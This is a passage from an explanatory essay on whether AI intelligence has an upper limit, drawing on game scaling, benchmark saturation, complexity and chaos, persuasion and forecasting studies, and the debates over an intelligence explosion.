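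On the 9×9 board, random play and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo points apart. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, a program needs about 10,000 times as much compute to go from random to perfect play. If it received ten million times as much, nearly all of that compute would be wasted, because the program can't improve on perfect play.

An AI could use the extra compute on a bigger board. Adding one row and one column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern continued, ten million times the compute would be enough to go from perfect play on a 9×9 board to perfect play on a board of about 17×17. So the ceiling Jones found comes from the board, and the same learning method has a higher ceiling on a harder problem.

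Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that in such results Elo grows with the logarithm of compute, but playing strength follows a power law. In Hex, ten times the compute adds 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Measured this way, strength grows faster than compute until the program gets close to perfect play.

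Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, but the best programs may be close to it. When they play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of computer tournaments start them from openings that favour one side. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, observes that the ratings of the top programs have levelled off somewhere above 3,500. He suspects that intelligence in general will also level off, at some multiple of human intelligence.

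In a comment under the post, Jeff Arle, a neurosurgeon, announced a 2025 paper, *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis*, whose subtitle refers to rethinking the ceiling on AI's cognition. An asymptote is a value that a curve approaches ever more slowly without reaching it. Howey supports the idea that intelligence has one with chess and with analogies from physics, such as the limit on the speed of objects. But chess ratings can level off because good play leads to a draw, and two programs that always draw will have equal ratings even if one understands the game better. To show that intelligence has an asymptote, one would need a similar curve for ability across many fields, measured with tasks hard enough to detect further improvement.

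Go is further from being solved. No one knows perfect play on the full 19×19 board, so any estimate of how far the best programs are from it is a guess. These programs can beat every professional and still have major weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program by slowly encircling its stones. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses.

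The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has an upper bound, similar to the perfect score in Hex. In March 2026, Noahpinion reports, he described intelligence as a conversion ratio and compared raising it to "making the ball rounder". Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

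Hex shows that such a bound can exist, but not how near we are to one in medicine or physics, because those fields have no equivalent of MoHex to test against. The rules of Hex also stay the same however well anyone plays, while a scientist who solves one problem can usually move on to another that was out of reach before, like a player given a larger board. And a Hex program can play millions of practice games at almost no cost, while a drug trial may take years. Games are therefore good evidence that more compute can bring smooth gains up to the limit of a task, but poor evidence of where the limit lies in work that keeps changing.

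### When AI runs out of test

A benchmark has a perfect score too, and AI has *saturated* it when the best models get nearly everything right. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI that improves its own coding, explains why progress must then appear to slow. If a model has 90 marks out of 100, its future gains can't total more than ten marks, so they must eventually shrink, even if its ability is growing explosively. This proof doesn't apply to a measure with no maximum, though the paper gives reasons, but no proof, for expecting progress to level off there as well.

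*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows how easily a test's limit can be mistaken for a limit on AI. It plots models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against the compute used to train them. The fitted curve flattens near 95%, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. But because scores can't exceed 100%, the curve would flatten even if the models were still improving quickly. Some of the questions that models still miss may also have wrong answers in the key, and greater intelligence wouldn't help with those.

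A harder test can distinguish between the two explanations. By early 2025 the leading models were scoring more than 90% on MMLU, the easier exam on which MMLU-Pro is based, and researchers responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The University of Sydney (2026) reported in January that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, ahead of GPT-5 with 25.3% and Grok 4 with 24.5%. An exam on which every good model scores over 90% could not have shown that 13-point gap between first and second place, so flat scores can hide progress. The university also warns that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which means rising scores can exaggerate progress.

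METR's time horizons have no maximum, but people have looked for a ceiling there too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, whereas METR had put that point far in the future. The same data can support either forecast because the first half of an S-curve looks very similar to exponential growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as their paper. One model's time horizon is a noisy measurement, but the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with a curve that was already levelling off.

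## Which problems stay hard for any intelligence?

Unlike Hex, most work has no perfect score that anyone could reach, but much of it contains obstacles that intelligence alone can't remove. A calculation may need more steps than any machine could take. A tiny measurement error may grow until it ruins a forecast. The answer may depend on a fact nobody has observed yet, or on other people, who don't always believe what they're told or act as expected.

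### Calculations that take too long

Some problems have no general method of solution. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose someone wrote a program H that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program, P, that uses H to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. If H predicts that P will finish, P runs for ever, and if H predicts that P will run for ever, P finishes. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

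The proof only rules out a method that can tell for every program whether it will finish. Programmers can often show that a particular program will finish, and an AI could do so for many more. The limit applies to people as much as to machines, so it is no reason to expect AI to stop near our level.

Other problems have a method, but it seems to take far too long. Suppose a driver wants to know whether some selection of his parcels weighs exactly as much as his van can carry. Each extra parcel doubles the number of possible selections. A computer that checks a billion selections a second can try all of them for 40 parcels in about 18 minutes. In the same time, a computer fifty times as fast could handle only 45 parcels, and one ten million times as fast only 63, because 23 extra parcels multiply the work by 8.4 million. Even the fastest of these computers would need four million years for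 100 parcels.

A cleverer method helps more than the extra speed. One from the 1970s splits the parcels into two groups, lists the total weight of every selection from each group, and looks for two totals, one from each list, that add up to the limit. It takes roughly as many steps for 80 parcels as trying every selection does for 40, though it needs much more memory. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of parcels. Most computer scientists suspect no method can avoid this, but nobody has proved it.

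The technology writer Ramez Naam used problems of this kind to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. He pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, and that simulating molecules is still hard. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the general argument roughly like this:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are extremely hard in this sense.
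2. No one can solve such problems except when they are small.
3. So the most capable agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern thinks each of these steps is false or doubtful. The first step relies on results that mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, but real tasks rarely need exact answers or involve the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible length, which is close enough for any delivery company. People can also change a problem to make it easier. If a warehouse robot sees too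 poorly to find its way, its owner can paint white lines on the floor.

Naam's own examples included some cases of protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids coils into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning patterns from known structures, without solving the underlying physics exactly.

Gwern replies to the last two steps that small advantages can have large consequences and can build on one another. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round of a contest has about a 90% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds.

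The complexity argument is stronger when someone has deliberately made a problem hard. With a good cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of guessing it. Even Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", the physical extreme described earlier, would need more than 10¹⁸ years to try every 256-bit key, assuming one operation per key. But an attacker doesn't have to guess the key. According to Gwern, the documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that America's National Security Agency intercepts computers in the post, exploits software bugs and steals keys. A superintelligent spy would presumably do the same, and so read the message without breaking the cipher.

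### Errors that keep growing

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Pinball is a simple example. If the ball hits a round post slightly to one side of where we expected, the curve of the post sends it off at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as the ball travels. For a nearly head-on hit,

new error = old error × (1 + 2L / R)

where L is the distance to the next bounce and R is the radius of the post plus that of the ball. If L is 10 centimetres and R is 5, each bounce makes the error five times as large.

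Suppose we know the ball's position to within a millimetre. The error grows to 5 millimetres after one bounce, 2.5 centimetres after two and 12.5 centimetres after three, and by then we can't say which post the ball will hit next. If we measured the position ten million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, we could predict only ten more bounces, because 5¹⁰ is about ten million. Each further bounce requires measuring five times more precisely again, but the ball and the posts consist of vibrating atoms, so there is little left to measure more finely.

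Weather is chaotic too, and forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that this kind of uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can be, because good decisions require predictions that extra computation can't supply.

Kaj Sotala examined this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a draft of a paper published the following year, using research on human experts. That research shows that practice makes people good at a job only if the job has regularities to learn and gives prompt feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters become very good, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. An AI that received as little feedback would have the same trouble.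 The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, and illustrated this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Over shorter periods, though, some people forecast much better than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a large tournament with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. The best participants, whom he called *superforecasters*, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" earns 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, and by the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300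 days ahead as well as the others predicted events 100 days ahead (60 days in a related study cited in the Hindustan Times article).

Even a perfect reasoner could not score 0 on every question. If an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone can know about it, the best forecast is 70%, and that forecast scores 0.42 on average.

Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real but probably too far above human ability to constrain AI much. The superforecasters' results support his claim that ordinary forecasters were well short of those limits. If politics were as chaotic as pinball, forecasting three times as far ahead would take an enormous gain in precision, so most people were probably losing accuracy through poor judgement rather than chaos. But we can't infer from these results how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

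An agent that can act needs less foresight than one that can only watch. A pinball player waits until the ball comes near and then uses the flippers, rather than working out thirty bounces in advance. Gwern cites a similar idea from John von Neumann, that we should predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A fast mind has an advantage at control because it can correct errors before they grow.

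### Facts that only experiments can supply

Archimedes may have been as gifted as Einstein, but he couldn't have discovered relativity, because he had neither the mathematics nor the measurements that led to it. Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that a superintelligence would be in the same position with anything we don't yet know. He has built a simple model of how far intelligence can speed up discovery when every idea has to be tested.

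In the model, a researcher has a pool of ideas, of which a share *r* would work. With probability β, the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise he picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore

π = β + (1 − β) r

Luuk uses β as his measure of intelligence. A test takes the same time whoever runs it, so intelligence can only reduce the number of wasted tests. For an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9, the formula gives these results:

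| Share of ideas that work | Tests per success, ordinary | Tests per success, superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 in 4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 10 | 1.1 | 9 times |

The speed-up can't exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine times, and it comes entirely from the ordinary researcher's failures. When good ideas are rarer, the superintelligence gains a larger lead without working any faster.

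Luuk then simulated longer projects in which some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and the speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even a researcher who never picked a bad idea needed the time of about nine tests, which was 902 units when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each took one. Compulsory waits for official approval further reduced the superintelligence's advantage, from 8.6 times to 2.8 in one set of simulations, because it had so few wasted tests to save and still had to wait for approval.

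The limit of nine times comes from the values chosen for β, which nobody has measured for a real scientist. Since β can't be more than 1, the largest possible speed-up over a person is one divided by that person's β. We can therefore use the model, like Legg and Hutter's score, to explain why there is a limit, but not to work out how high it is.

It also assumes that each test examines only one idea, which underestimates what a clever experimenter can do. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests, but if we number the samples in binary, we need only ten. The first test uses a mixture of all the samples whose first binary digit is 1, the second a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of positive and negative results gives the number of the infected sample, and a laboratory can run all ten tests on the same day. Ten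 is the minimum for any experimenter, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

A more intelligent researcher could also get more out of old data, as AlphaFold 2 did with protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, but argues that such reasoning still needs confirmation. His example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But much of that delay was the time people took to design, fund and build a powerful enough collider, and better engineers might have shortened it a great deal.

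The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with earlier inventions such as electricity. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their tests slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in drug testing and economic policy, because society won't let AI experiment freely on people.

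The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence much sooner, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice. Self-driving cars took decades because their software needed far more experience, and future AI may need less. This answer works well for driving, where the information was always available and the software learned from it slowly, but less well for medicine. Doctors who want to know whether a drug helps patients survive for five years may find early signs in a blood test, but they have to wait five years for the full answer.

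Luuk makes an exception for software, because a program can test another program at computer speed. Mathematics doesn't need outside experiments either. AI could therefore get very far ahead of us in those fields while its progress in medicine still depends on how fast patients recover or fall ill.

### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI outclasses us at chess because human limitations matter unusually much there. In many other tasks, they think trained people have already removed nearly all the error that doesn't come from chance. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

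The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error will always remain but sees no reason to think that humans have reached the minimum. People differ enormously in forecasting skill, and the best forecasters keep being surpassed. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters. Teams and better ways of combining predictions have since beaten both. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for assigning accurate probabilities to election results, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had ended up at the limit.

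The current record is therefore poor evidence of a limit. AI may still not beat it by much, and the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may offer little room for improvement. Since the essay appeared, researchers have compared AI with skilled people at both tasks.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To give the human persuaders a chance, the researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research,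 and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they showed no statistically significant improvement. In the first two experiments, each human persuader was estimated to be less effective than the AI.

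Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted how far people's opinions moved, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence, at least for this kind of conversation.

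In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they detected no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new decision to donate.

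A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. This overstates the case on persuasion. Their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's view of a policy isn't an example of that, and getting them to give a few pence to a children's charity is only a mild one. The experiments are still strong evidence against the belief behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. But they tested only text conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend or an experienced salesman might do better.

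The AI also moved opinion less than twice as far as the debaters did. A shift fifty times as large as theirs was impossible, because it would have been 415 points on a 100-point scale.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI programs with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In early 2026 it gave ten professionals 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before a certain date. It combined the professionals' answers into a team forecast and did the same for leading AI programs. On a scale where zero is a tie, the AI team scored −1.25, which put it behind the professionals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could be due to chance.

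The earlier results had favored the professionals much more. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. On those four scores alone, AI seemed to be making no progress against professionals, or even falling behind. In 2026, nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every AI program.

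The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, as Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of an AI winning the summer cup at 15%. An AI won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. The winning program's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months, which is too short to test forecasts that span years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

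A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions that people and machines answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that has not been updated for two years. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells the services of superforecasters, but the institute admits that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

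Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, but barely. AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters and hasn't clearly passed them. Alexander, who usually disagrees with the two, considers this an excellent test of their theory. If AI levels off at the level of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people are close to the limit. He expects a fairly clear answer within two years.

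Some forecasting results hint at a limit. Some ForecastBench questions come from betting markets, and forecasters see the market's price when they answer. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, had reliably done better than that price. This could mean that good market prices already contain most of what anyone can know, or that the test is too small to detect a slight advantage. AI forecasters can sometimes find wrong prices, since the developers of one system turned $35 into $1.94 million on a betting market in seven months. But Alexander suspects that much of this gain came from speed, because an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets every week.

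AI also has some room to improve. A year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, AI systems had particular trouble with questions like "if this party wins, how will the chance of a stock market crash change?" The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still worse at these questions than superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* adds that AI systems can't always open web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply the rules of probability. These failures aren't caused by chance in the world, so correcting them should make forecasts more accurate.

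An AI forecast can already be over a thousand times cheaper than one from a team of superforecasters, with roughly the same accuracy on ordinary questions. A team's forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while Alexander paid one AI company $8 for a forecast that took five minutes.

### When a better mind can't get a better result

If AI's forecasting scores stopped rising, we couldn't tell whether AI had stopped becoming more intelligent or there was nothing more to find out from the questions. The same is true of a saturated benchmark. Kahneman and Klein describe poker as a game in which the best moves reliably improve a player's chances but the outcome remains uncertain. Even a perfect player loses some hands, and those losses don't show that he could have thought harder. Similarly, a perfect reasoner would have to wait for the drug trial and would lose track of the pinball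 after about a dozen bounces. These are limits on what a mind can achieve with the information and time it has, even if intelligence itself has no ceiling.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should judge AI by its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, rather than by its intelligence. But we can't infer much about an AI's total power from a low limit in one activity. An AI that forecasts slightly better and argues slightly more persuasively than its rivals, and does both at a thousandth of the cost, can take part in far more contests than they can, and it needs only a small advantage in each.

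## Where would self-improving AI stop?

Physics, chaos and missing facts limit what any mind can do, but self-improving AI might stop well short of those limits because further research would improve it too little. How far it would get depends on how much each improvement helps it make the next one. The time each improvement takes would determine how soon it gets there.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

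I. J. Good's 1965 argument has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody builds an *ultraintelligent machine*, which far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

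Ord notes that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. The repetition also doesn't follow from the other steps, since a machine that designs better machines than we can might still be unable to design one better than itself. But Good's machine is far more intelligent than we are from the start, so it would leave us behind even if nothing ever improved on it.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*:

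1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will later be AI more intelligent than any person, which he calls AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will later be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can keep improving. For the third, he uses Good's chain of machines and adds a *proportionality thesis*, under which any increase in designers' intelligence raises their ability to design intelligent machines by at least the same proportion. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then build one 10% more intelligent than itself.

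If we assume for now that intelligence has a ratio scale, 42 rounds of 10% improvement are enough to pass fifty times the starting level, and 170 are enough to pass ten million times. So neither argument requires unlimited intelligence, only enough room above the human level. For Chalmers, that means a gap like the one between us and mice.

Chalmers's argument requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from round to round. If the first round added 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, AI would never get more than about 21% above its starting point.

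His evidence that the gains would keep up is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Both replies seem right, and they matter because the thesis has to hold for dozens or hundreds of rounds of self-improvement.

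### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet argued as early as 2012, in *The Singularity is not coming*, that a self-improving AI's intelligence would stagnate rather than explode. He made the full case in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded.

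Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no books and a small vocabulary, and could achieve little. Similarly, he thought a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably do no better than a smart person. People with very high IQs don't have extraordinary power over the world, as he would expect if brains mattered more.

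Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different design could do. The smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human could. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. AlphaGo Zero is a good answer to the claim that a mind needs human culture to surpass us. It is weaker evidence about science, where practice takes time and resources and the rules aren't known in advance.

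Chollet next argued that no individual could ever design a human-level AI. He said civilisation as a whole will do it, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics, so a single AI won't be able to design something greater than itself either. He wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold and giving them computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times as fast, but said the pace would certainly not stay the same.

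Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. He thinks one good mind can outdo a crowd because people combine their abilities so badly. This is a problem for an intelligence explosion that depends on running many copies, since adding more would achieve little if they combined as badly as the chess players. Yudkowsky attributes people's difficulty in combining their abilities to the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid.

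Chollet's last main argument was that the world is full of systems that improve themselves, and they don't explode. Better robots help to build better robots, and a larger empire can conquer more land. Eventually something else becomes a bottleneck, or opponents push back, and growth ends up linear or S-shaped. He thought science was the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and it achieved about as much in physics from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

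Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially even though it too has bottlenecks. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science, but mostly blamed bureaucracy, and conceded that physics might be running out of easy discoveries. They disagree partly because economists measure output in dollars, while Chollet was counting major advances.

Yudkowsky and Chollet agree that an intelligence explosion would end somewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that growth would stop when the AI ran out of atoms and usable energy, but he doesn't think this limit makes it safe, since a supernova isn't infinitely hot either and would still kill anyone nearby. Chollet expects bottlenecks to stop the growth much earlier, before AI gets far beyond human level.

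### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence. He doubts that it would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to get several orders of magnitude beyond us, and gives five reasons:

1. **Burden of proof.** Growth this fast and this sustained would be extraordinary, so we should want extraordinary evidence before we believe in it.
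2. **Harder ideas.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one.
3. **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process could become instant and the rest stayed as slow as before, the whole would be only ten times as fast.
4. **Physical constraints.** Chips run into heat, cost and the size of atoms. New factories and power supplies also take time to build.
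5. **Weak returns to computing.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

Thorstad also supports the last point with the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He says anyone who believes that should explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why it would give AI the powers they expect.

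He challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. Winning odds in chess have, which meets his challenge. But they only measure success at one game, so they give little support to the larger claim.

The burden of proof is a weaker reason than the others, because how much evidence we should demand depends on how surprising an intelligence explosion would be, which is part of the dispute. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious obstacle. Thorstad allows that it may not stop research that goes only a little beyond what we know, but he thinks even a mild decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. His objections are therefore much stronger against AI ten million times more intelligent than humans than against AI fifty times more intelligent.

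### The growth equation

Economists and AI forecasters usually describe self-improvement with a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how much a more able AI speeds up its own improvement. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and leaves it unchanged if r is 0.

The easiest way to see the effect is to look at how long each doubling of A takes. Every doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the equation gives these results:

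| r | Each doubling takes | Time to fifty times | Time to ten million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 98 years | 20 million years |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as long | 29 years | 15,000 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 11 years | 47 years |
| 3/2 | 0.7 times as long | 5.9 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | half as long | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but A still eventually passes every level. Diminishing returns therefore slow AI's growth in this equation without setting a ceiling. Ord points out that this results from the equation's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling.

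Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A goes to infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a similar rule and works out when limits on electricity, cooling and data transfer would be enough by themselves to rule out a singularity.

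As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field believes that AI's ability will become infinite. The equation might describe part of the growth well and then fail. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model that fitted the past growth of the world's population to a curve of this kind and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

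### Is r above 1 for AI software?

The research equation from an earlier section gives a way to calculate r. In it, the growth rate of technology (A) is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated work, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. If A is the efficiency of its software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives

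r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. As ideas get harder to find, β rises and r falls. Thorstad cites research on computer chips, where progress kept its pace from 1971 to 2014 even though research became eighteen times less productive. The industry made up for this by spending far more money and hiring many more people.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate the returns to AI software research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also use the symbol r, but define it as how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This equals λ divided by β, so it is also above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 3/4 and β is 1/2, their r is 1.5 and the exponent in the growth equation is 1.25.

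If doubling research more than doubles the software's efficiency, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling of research takes less time. If efficiency less than doubles, the next doubling takes longer.

Researchers estimate the number by comparing how fast software has become more efficient with how fast the research behind it has grown. If efficiency doubled every eight months while total research doubled every twelve, the number would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson concluded that the true number could well be above 1. But in a later forecast, Davidson and Tom Houlden allowed for anything from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both an explosion and a slowdown. Past researchers also got more computing power for their experiments every year, while AI researchers limited to the same chips would not.

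Ord adds that in this model the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making the researchers smarter.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

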